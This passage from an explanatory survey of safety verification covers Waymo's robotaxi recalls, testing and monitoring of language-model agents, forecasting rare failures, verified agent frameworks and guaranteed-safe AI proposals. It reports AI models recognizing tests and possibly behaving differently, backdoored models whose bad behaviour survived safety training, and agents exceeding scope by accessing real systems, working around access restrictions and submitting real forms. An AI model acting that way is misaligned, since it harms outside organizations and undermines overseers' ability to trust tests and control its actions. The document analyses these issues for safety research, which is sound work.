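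The June update addressed both problems. It made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be inside one. Waymo also expanded the help its remote staff could give to a car that had entered a zone. The first version of its filing with NHTSA, dated 17 June, only outlined these changes. Waymo added the details on 2 July, after all the cars had the update.

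The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers, citing the new recall documents, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, then banned Waymo from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another that had tried to get past a police car slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo soon suspended freeway driving nationwide.

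On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic. Rivers reports that the recall documents list 4,488 vehicles, including cars with the newer sixth-generation system. One press report gave the number as 3,871, but that figure is from the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars.

Waymo described the circumstances of the incidents as unusual and reported no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). But the California regulator called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working.

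The absence of collisions is weak evidence that such entries are safe. At 95% confidence, 11 entries without a collision are compatible with a collision in up to about 24% of entries. (This figure uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/11), because the rule of three's estimate of 3/11 is less accurate with so few trials.) Cones cannot stop a car, so workers behind them rely on drivers staying out. The regulator did not have to wait for an injury to conclude that the cars were violating a property that mattered.

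Stopping is a poor general fallback on a freeway. At 65 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 104 metres to stop. A taxi that halts in an open lane may leave the next driver less than that. If it halts inside the closed lane, it avoids traffic but may be among workers and machines, and it still has to get out. Slowing down, as the June update required, is safer than continuing at full speed, but the car has to recognize the zone first.

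The more dependable fallback was to take the cars off freeways altogether. Waymo could do this before it understood the fault, just as the hospital could switch off its alarm. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a repair. The drawback is that the taxis now make the same trips on slower streets with more pedestrians and cyclists.

### When a police officer is out of sight

During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections. Drivers must follow an officer's directions even if a traffic light shows something else. The second November recall concerned this situation. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

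The cars could evidently recognize an officer's signals, so engineers had foreseen the basic situation. What they seem to have missed is how long an instruction should last. Two properties look almost the same:

- While an officer is signalling the car to stop, it does not enter the intersection.
- After an officer has signalled the car to stop, it does not enter the intersection until the officer signals it to go.

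A car that starts driving when a passing truck hides the officer satisfies the first property but violates the second. An open-loop check, which evaluates one moment at a time, cannot detect the violation, because driving on looks correct when the light is green and no officer is visible. The car has to remember the officer's instruction, and the check has to cover the whole sequence to test whether it does.

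But the second property can also leave the car waiting forever. If the officer walks away while hidden behind the truck, the signal to go will never come, and the car's sensors can't detect that the officer has left until the truck moves. A time limit would eventually release the car, but it might be too early if the truck is still there. Asking a remote employee would help in a single case, but requests could pile up again if many officers are directing traffic during a large outage.

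The freeway incident that California cited also involved a police instruction, called a traffic break. A patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it, usually so that somebody can clear the road ahead. A few days after Waymo completed its update for intersections, one of its cars tried to overtake a patrol car doing this and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before he moved to California, but when he met his first one, he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because it seemed the obvious thing to do.

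In a traffic break, the safe response is to follow the patrol car slowly, because a sudden stop would be dangerous, but at an intersection it may be safer to wait. A general rule to obey the police covers both cases, but a developer can test it only by listing the forms that instructions take, and officers can improvise new ones. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not really a police officer, or if an officer sends it onto a highway where it is not allowed to drive. The second case has become more likely since Waymo withdrew from freeways. A car diverted towards a freeway ramp would have to disobey the officer, leave its approved operating conditions, or stop and block the diversion.

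## Testing language-model agents before release

A language-model agent is the kind of model behind a chatbot, connected to ordinary software that lets it act. The model writes a request, for example to open a file or submit a form. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request. Developers check these agents with tests, monitoring and outside reviews. So far they can prove properties only of the software around the model.

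### Why these agents are the hardest case

A driverless taxi can meet endless situations, but they all occur on roads, and it can only steer, brake and accelerate. A language-model agent may receive any text, including web pages and emails from strangers, and it can do whatever its tools allow. Those tools may also change after the developer has finished testing. For example, a shop may add a payment step to its website, or a company may connect the agent to a new database. The agent's network is still the one that passed the tests, but the tests did not cover these new conditions.

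It is also hard to write down what the agent must not do. A program can check "never closer than 500 feet" from two positions, but there is no agreed property for "never do harm". Deleting a folder is correct if the user wanted to clear out old copies, but harmful if the folder held the only copy of the user's files. The command is the same in both cases, so the property has to refer to what the user wanted and what the folder contained.

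Developers can collect specific examples of failures instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, to give developers particular failures to measure. Such a list can grow, but it never covers harms nobody has thought of.

Analysing the model itself with a verifier cannot fill these gaps either, since even the largest network in the 2026 verification competition was tiny compared with a leading language model.

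### What one developer checks

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Its longest argument, structured as a safety case, is about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed throughout a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known flaws.

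The evidence for these claims comes from several checks, each of which is partial in at least one of the four ways described earlier.

| Check | How it is partial |
| --- | --- |
| Tests of what the models can do, including without being noticed | Sampled runs and narrower conditions, because testers choose the tasks |
| An alignment assessment, which looks for signs of unintended aims | Sampled runs and narrower conditions, because a model may recognize a test |
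| Experience with earlier models and with training designed to cause problems | Narrower conditions, because a new model may go wrong in a new way |
| Automated monitoring of use inside the company | Fewer properties, because a monitor looks for certain kinds of behaviour |
| Sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), code reviews and filters that block actions | Part of the system, because they limit a model's effects and leave its aims unexamined |
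| A list of ways in which a catastrophe could happen | Fewer properties, because it leaves out smaller harms and unlisted catastrophes |

Using several checks helps if they fail for different reasons. For example, a sandbox can still contain a model that has passed its alignment tests by recognizing them. But some weaknesses affect several checks at once. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, which would weaken the evidence from both the tests and experience with earlier models.

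A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

The tests of ability have a different problem. They have become too easy for the models. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on its abilities. Solving a task shows only a minimum level of ability, so even a rough estimate of the limit depends on tasks the model fails. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably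 automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and pursued the wrong measures of success.

Developers tie safeguards to thresholds of ability. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

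Results also depend heavily on how a test begins. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the published test results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one test of reckless actions, the model failed in 0.8% of cases, compared with 25% for Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, in which part of the exchange was already written when the model took over, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases. That was about half the rate of the model it was compared with, but more than 20 times the 0.8%. The two tests do not measure exactly the same behaviour, but anyone who had seen only the first result would have expected far fewer failures in the second test.

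### When a model recognizes the test

Language models often notice that they are being tested and sometimes say so, although most software tests assume that the program does not know. Willison (2025) quotes the document published with Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic explains why it left out the full results of one set of tests. The tests put the model into three extreme situations to see whether it would commit serious crimes. The model showed many clear signs of recognizing the tests, and Anthropic suspected that it had often recognized them without saying so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

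A model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well in one setting and badly in another, and the bad behaviour survived standard safety training. The experiment shows that a model can behave well during training and testing but badly elsewhere. Because the researchers trained the bad behaviour on purpose, the experiment does not show how often it arises by itself.

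More tests would not correct the error. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of tests. The measured failure rate is then 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%. Running a million such tests would measure this rate very precisely, but it would still be ten times too low. To correct the estimate, the developer would need to know how often the agent recognizes tests, including when it doesn't say so. Anthropic's risk report also lists this as a limitation, since such recognition may be more common than the company believes.

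### One failure in a million conversations

Even if a model behaved the same in tests as in use, tests would miss rare failures. Suppose it fails in one conversation in a million. The probability that 10,000 test conversations contain at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion conversations would contain about 1,000 failures. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion conversations.

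Agents make this worse because one task can involve many actions. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and a task takes 200 actions, about one task in 5,000 fails.

Monitoring real use covers far more conversations than testing does, but a low percentage can still mean many cases. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitors found Mythos Preview working around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its outputs. At a rate just under that limit, a billion outputs would include almost 100,000 cases.

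### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A test normally records only whether the model gave a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to giving one.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Jones and colleagues define a question's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They can calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer without waiting for it to appear, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text. This works even if the answer's probability is one in a billion.

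Their forecast then works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every question in a test set, for example 1,000 questions.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of n, where a fraction 1/n of the questions score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of questions expected in use.

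The line follows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics also used to predict the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of a few patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution, for which the scores form a straight line. In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p by the same factor.

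Suppose the lowest probability is one in a million among the top 1% of questions and one in 10,000 among the top 0.1%. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies it by two thirds.

| Number of questions | −log p | Expected probability for the worst question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
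| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

Asking each of the first 1,000 questions once would very likely produce no failures. The forecast would still show that, among a million questions, one will probably produce a harmful answer about once in every 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests. In a second experiment, they varied the standing instructions a company gives a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They compared their forecasts with those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts their average errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

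| What they forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the simpler method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 50 | 250 |
| How many requests have a high probability of getting a key detail | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful answer, from 1,000 requests | 20 | 320 |
| How many sets of instructions lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

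Forecasts with an average error of a factor of 50 can still be useful, because these probabilities range over many powers of ten and a few very bad forecasts raise the average. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were right to within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, forecasts for the worst request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because a developer may rely on them when deciding to release a model.

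Those experiments mostly concerned one exact answer or keyword. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted how many contained useful information. The typical error for the worst request was only a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether that request would succeed more than half the time.

The predictions covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the test set, but going from 1,000 test questions to a billion conversations is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they could not check this because it would have taken millions to billions of real measurements.

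The method also assumes that the questions asked after release come from the same source as the test questions. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. Even a trial with real users would not capture changes that happen after the trial.

A small change to a model's environment can make an accurate forecast of its failures far too low. Suppose a forecast correctly puts the failure rate at one conversation in a million. The developer then adds a tool that appears in only one conversation in 1,000, but the model fails in 1% of those. The expected number of failures in a billion conversations rises from 1,000 to about 11,000, and no measurement made before the tool existed could have predicted this. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on real conversations as they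 arrive. That would reveal a gradual rise in risk, but the first failures with a new tool might come before there were enough data to detect the added risk.

### Tests that reached real websites

In four of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions. The assumption that nothing in the environment was real was false, and no monitor was checking it.

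Anthropic's first search for the incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It missed some transcripts of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The larger search is reassuring, although Claude is from the same family of models as the agents and might miss some of the same problems.

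The models' false belief that they were in a simulation does not fully explain their behaviour, at least in one case. Anthropic tested this by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions. Anthropic adds that the models never went beyond trying to solve the exercise, never tried to hide their actions and sometimes tried to stop. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack.

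A separate incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and this time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The rate applies to this type of exercise with safeguards switched off, so it doesn't estimate the rate for an agent that books hotels.

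Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that were less severe but closer to everyday use, since some happened while its own staff were using Claude. It groups them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits on Claude's own tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

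The sensitive forms show how much the setting matters. On a practice copy of the website, the same form with the same text would not have reached anyone. A property such as "the agent fills in the form correctly" would have held on both the practice copy and the real site, so it does not distinguish between them.

Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another measure, a filter that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The filter works like the shields for learning agents, except that it has to recognize dangerous actions from examples and has no proved list of safe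 states.

Cutting an agent off from the internet during tests protects outsiders, but it also makes the tests less like real use, so they predict less about how the agent will behave after release. Imitation websites are simpler than real ones, don't change unless somebody updates them, and may be easier for a model to recognize as fake. A reasonable compromise might be to test on real websites whose owners have agreed to take part, though this would cover only a small part of the web.

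### What outside reviewers could conclude

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its feedback.

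Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or on evidence that the models had the intended aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

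An argument from limited abilities gets weaker with each new model, and the tests that support it are running out, as METR found with its 38 tasks. If the next model can do serious harm, the same conclusion will need much better evidence about its aims or the safeguards.

OpenAI now wants a written argument of this kind before it continues any major training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines on technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour.

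On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safety measures at three stages. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. When staff start using a model, the focus shifts to alignment tests and close monitoring. At public release, it shifts to misuse and failures at scale. A model needs a review before it moves to each new stage, much like the staged approval described for the sepsis alarm.

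OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. As with the warehouse robot, the delay matters because of how much the system can do before it stops. An agent that makes one request per second could make 35 more after the order, and 200 copies could make 7,000. Those requests may do no harm in a sandbox without internet access. But a 35-second delay would be far too slow for agents with access to bank accounts, which would need a check before each action.

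### Proving the software between the model and the world

Nobody can prove what a language model will write, but everything it writes has to pass through ordinary software before it has any effect. Engineers can verify that software with existing methods. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, report how more than 20 leaders and experts ranked the most important work in AI security. Permission rules for agents came third and formal verification of security properties ninth. (One of the lead authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, which the paper discloses.)

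Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, give such a proof for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. A framework is the program that passes requests from the model to its tools. In their version, the model's text is first converted into one of four kinds of action. The proof covers three properties:

always (the agent reads a file → the file is in its workspace)

always (the agent calls a tool → the tool is on the approved list)

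always (the number of steps is within the limit)

They represent the model as a procedure with nothing inside, which may return any action at any time. Fisher, Dennis and Webster used the same idea in reverse when they checked an aircraft's decision program for every combination of perceptions. The core of the argument is an induction:

1. At the start, the agent has read no files, called no tools and taken no steps, so all three properties hold.
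2. Suppose they hold at some later point and the model requests an arbitrary action. If the rules permit the action, the framework carries it out, and the properties still hold. If they don't, the framework does nothing, and the properties hold as before.
3. The properties therefore hold after every step, however many there are.

This argument doesn't depend on the model's size, training or aims. A proof for today's model is therefore still valid for next year's, and it holds whether or not the model recognizes tests. The proof also covers whole runs of unlimited length, which no verifier can do for the network itself.

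The full proof uses a short abstract description of what the framework may do and a more detailed model of how it does it. Moon and Varshney prove that every step of the detailed model corresponds to a permitted step of the abstract one. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks the proof and translates the verified program into Python, the language PocketFlow is written in. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the resulting program recorded only permitted ones.

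Moon and Varshney applied their method to two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Language models wrote most of the specifications and proofs, which used to be the laborious part. The Dafny verifier accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per program path.

A model that writes both a property and its proof could choose a property that is true of any program. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney had the model write the property without seeing the framework's code. They also damaged each proof on purpose and required Dafny to reject the damaged version. For the second agent, the standard template had no field for the main thing the agent did. When they let the model see the code for comparison, it left the corresponding field empty, so the property about that field was true only because it applied to nothing, and it still passed all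 the checks. The rule for oncoming aircraft also had nothing to apply to, and so held, whenever the sensors missed the other aircraft.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, which Moon and Varshney state. Every effect the agent can have must pass through the verified framework. The conversion of the model's text into actions must work correctly, and so must Dafny, the operating system and the hardware. The rules must also be correct. The proof does not model timing or several processes running at once. Moon and Varshney also recommend running the framework inside a sandbox in case an assumption fails.

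The proof is more useful when the permitted actions are narrow. It rules out a lot for an agent that may only read files in one folder. If the approved list includes a tool that runs any command, the proof shows only that the agent used an approved tool, and that tool can do almost anything. Programming agents are most useful with this kind of tool. Their developers can divide it into narrower ones, such as "run the tests" and "save this file", but the agent can then no longer do some tasks. PocketFlow also has only four kinds of action, while larger frameworks have dozens, and Moon and Varshney have not yet shown that the method works in those frameworks.

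### Checking what an agent has done

Some requirements can't be reduced to a list of approved tools because they depend on what the user asked for. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) checks such requirements against the record of an agent's actions. Many developers give these records to another language model and ask whether the agent behaved well. *FORMALJUDGE* uses the second model only for simple facts and leaves the reasoning to a verifier.

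In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The system proceeds as follows:

1. A language model breaks the request down into facts to look up, such as the total cost, the arrival date and the first night of the hotel.
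2. A program reads the facts it can find directly in the records, and the language model supplies the rest.
3. The requirements become formulas: total cost ≤ budget, and if there is a flight, first hotel night ≥ arrival date.
4. A verifier evaluates the formulas. The cost of $750 is acceptable, but 15 March is before 16 March, so the booking fails.

The verifier reaches the right answer here, although the second formula is weaker than the request. A hotel booking that started on 20 March would satisfy that formula but leave the user without a room for four nights. This is the same kind of mistake as proving that a robot eventually stops when it was required to stop immediately.

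Zhou and colleagues tested the system on three sets of tasks, using records from seven models. On average, it was 16.6% more accurate than language models that judged the records directly. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the system detected deception by agents ten times that model's size with over 90% accuracy. When agents received the verifier's objections and tried again, measured accuracy rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds, while feedback from ordinary language-model judges did not improve it.

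These figures measure agreement with a panel of three leading language models, whose majority vote counted as the truth. If the panel overlooked a problem, a judge that overlooked it too would have scored as correct. The figures are still useful for comparing methods, but 99.8% does not mean that only two actions in 1,000 were unsafe.

Each proof is also reliable only if the facts it starts from are correct. If a check needs ten facts from the language model and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right only about 90% of the time. The method suits requirements about numbers and dates, because a program can read those directly. For a fact such as "the email does not reveal anything confidential", the verifier has to rely on the model's judgement. A check on a completed record cannot prevent the action. To do that, the developer has to run the check on the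 agent's plan before the agent carries it out.

### Permitted actions in a changed setting

A proof like the one for PocketFlow guarantees that the agent performs only permitted actions, but someone chose those permissions based on what the actions did at the time. The following cases involve an office agent with a verified framework.

| What happens | The proved properties | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
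| The model requests a file outside its workspace | Kept, because the framework refuses | No harm |
| The model reads a permitted file and summarizes it wrongly | Kept | A misleading report |
| A supplier changes its "reserve" button from a free hold to a firm order, and the agent uses it | Kept | An unwanted purchase |
| A colleague moves salary records into the workspace, and the agent quotes them in a report | Kept | A breach of privacy |
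| A mailing list that used to be internal now includes customers, and the agent writes to it | Kept | A leak |

The proof prevents harm only in the first case. In the last three, neither the agent nor the framework has changed, and every action was harmless when the owner approved it. A framework could store a description of each tool and stop when the description changes. This would be a run-time monitor for the assumption behind the permission. It would detect the supplier's new button if the supplier updated the description, but not the salary records or the new names on the mailing list, because those changes happen outside the tools.

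The owner can require a person to confirm every purchase and every message to a large group. This is a workable fallback for a few actions a day, but with hundreds of requests, the person may start approving them without reading, or the requests may pile up, as they did for Waymo's remote staff. To decide automatically which permitted actions have become harmful, the software would need to predict their consequences using a model of the world outside the framework.

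## The proposal to prove AI systems safe against a model of the world

Some researchers want to build a model of the world that can predict such consequences, and to let an AI system act only after a proof shows that the risk in the model is low enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that the most capable systems will need this. Its co-author Seshia had explained in 2016 why an environment like rush-hour traffic is so hard to model.

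Much like the warehouse proof, the approach has three parts: a world model, a verifier, and a property, which the proposal calls a safety specification. The specification is often a limit on the probability of a violation. Ideally, the verifier also produces a certificate, a proof that other people can check.

### A certificate for an electricity grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), suggests balancing an electricity grid as an early application. Supply has to match demand from second to second. If demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current drops, and if it drops too far, customers lose power.

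Suppose an AI system decides every hour how much each power station should produce and how much capacity to keep in reserve. With invented numbers, the three parts might look like this:

| Part | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| World model | Each station's maximum output and chance of failing, the capacity of the power lines, and the range of possible demand and wind |
| Safety specification | The probability of a shortage in the next hour is at most 1 in 100,000 |
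| Verifier | A program that checks a proof that the proposed schedule meets this limit in the model |

The certificate is then a proof of the following statement:

if condition A holds at the start of the hour → the probability of a shortage within the hour is at most 1 in 100,000

Condition A might be that all stations are running, demand is within the forecast range and at least 1,000 megawatts are in reserve. The proof covers every state that meets this condition.

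Finding such a proof can be very hard, but checking it is easy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. A powerful AI system could therefore search for the proof, and the operator would have to trust only the checker and the model of the world, not that system. The verifier can also examine the schedule without analysing the network that produced it. Shields for learning agents and verified software around language models work in a similar way, but here the model has to cover much more of the world.

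The specification in the example is narrow, since a schedule could meet it and still overload an old transformer beside a house. Dalrymple proposes a broader kind of specification, which limits the probability that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. For a grid, somebody has to define "nothing". If it means sending the stations no schedule, the grid would soon fail, and almost any schedule would look harmless by comparison. A better baseline would be the schedule that human operators would have used.

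### Failures that nobody can learn from

Dalrymple and colleagues want more than tests partly because tests miss problems. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also note that about 25% of American bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the collapse rate to under 0.4% per decade.

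Engineers could study those collapses because each one destroyed a single bridge. But Dalrymple and colleagues also address warnings that advanced AI could threaten human survival, and nobody would be left to learn from such a failure. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that nearly all theories of machine learning assume that a learner can recover from any error. That assumption fails for a driverless car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

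Suppose a system has 30 hidden faults, engineers discover each one only when it causes a failure, and each failure has a 5% chance of being irreparable. The chance of finding all 30 without an irreparable failure is then 0.95^30, or about 21%.

This is a good reason to prevent some failures in advance, but it does not show that a proof can prevent them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* recommends that an agent ask a person for help when a situation differs too much from those it knows. The agent would not ask at the rewired warehouse crossing, because the crossing looks familiar. The argument also depends on who has to survive. A fatal taxi crash is irreparable for the victim, although the company can still repair its software. The argument is strongest for failures that would leave nobody able to repair anything.

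### One bound for several models

Nobody knows the exact chance that a power station will fail. The verifier can deal with this by proving the bound for every model in a set:

highest probability of a violation in any model of the set ≤ δ

Suppose the grid has two stations of 600 megawatts each and 1,000 megawatts in reserve. The reserve can replace one station but not both, so a shortage occurs if both fail in the same hour. Engineers consider three models:

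1. In mild weather, each station fails with a probability of 0.1% per hour, independently of the other.
2. In severe cold, this probability rises to 0.3%.
3. The weather is mild, but both stations depend on one gas pipeline, which fails with a probability of 0.01% per hour.

| Models in the set | Highest risk of a shortage per hour | Risk over a year at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild weather | 1 in a million | 0.9% |
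| Mild weather and severe cold | 9 in a million | 7.6% |
| All three | 101 in a million | 59% |

The specification allows a risk of 10 in a million per hour, so the schedule passes for the first two sets and fails for the third. Adding a model to a set can never lower the highest risk, and here a single shared pipeline affects it far more than the weather does. The limit is also weaker than it sounds, because 10 in a million per hour adds up to 8.4% per year.

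The operator could add 200 megawatts of reserve to cover the loss of both stations, but would pay for it every hour, even if the stations turn out to have separate pipelines. Trying to rule out the third model from operating data would instead take about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, without the two stations failing together, by the rule of three. Checking a map of the gas network for a shared pipeline would take an afternoon. This is a practical reason to write models that people can read, since people often know things that are not in the data.

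If there is evidence about how likely each model is, the verifier can average their risks instead. With weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, the average risk is 2.7 in a million and the schedule passes. But if the shared pipeline exists, the real risk is still 101 in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues want to use probabilities where there is good evidence for them and sets where there isn't. For human behaviour, they suggest a set of possible behaviours for each person.

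Sets also cover some kinds of change. Conditions may switch from mild to severe at any hour without invalidating the proof, as with the shields built on ranges of probabilities. A cyberattack that stops ten stations at once would be outside the example's set. Engineers can add such an attack to the set, but the schedule will then need far more reserve.

### When observations stop matching the model

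Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a run-time monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong. Suppose the grid has 40 stations. In the severe-cold model, an average of about 2.9 fail per day, and eight or more fail on only about one day in 100. A monitor that raises an alarm at eight failures could detect a cold spell worse than the model allows. It would not detect an unknown shared pipeline, because the first sign would be the shortage itself.

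After an alarm, the operator can't simply switch the controller off, because the grid still has to match supply and demand. Dalrymple calls for a backup policy that stays safe in a wider range of situations, though it performs worse in normal ones. On the grid, it might keep twice the usual reserve and leave the schedule to human operators. Like any fallback, this policy depends on an assumption, in this case that enough power stations are still working to provide that reserve.

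Certificates can also expire, because the chance that the model has been wrong grows over time. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same formula as the earlier calculation for the warehouse robot. If the grid model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong each hour, a proved property holds in the real world with a probability of at least 99.8% for a day and at least 42% for a year. Renewing the certificate every day with the same uncorrected model leaves the yearly figure at 42%, so renewal helps only if somebody uses new observations to improve the model.

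### Agents that write their own models

Delgrange proposes that agents do this themselves. The agent would learn a world model that a verifier can check, and update its guarantees as it learns. When it enters unfamiliar surroundings, it would go through the following loop:

1. A language model proposes a specification, or divides the task into smaller ones, based on instructions and the agent's first observations.
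2. It writes a short program that describes how the surroundings seem to behave. This program is the world model.
3. A model checker compares the program with the specification and reports any counterexamples.
4. The language model corrects the program or the smaller tasks.
5. The agent carries out one of these tasks, collects new observations and starts again.

If a warehouse corridor is blocked, the language model would change the specification, write a new program and submit it to the verifier. The robot would then plan a route around the blockage. The verifier would also track how reliable the world model is in each part of the warehouse. If traffic patterns changed and the safety margin shrank, the verifier could reject risky changes in behaviour and send the robot to collect more data. The rarely used shortcut from the earlier example would remain uncertified.

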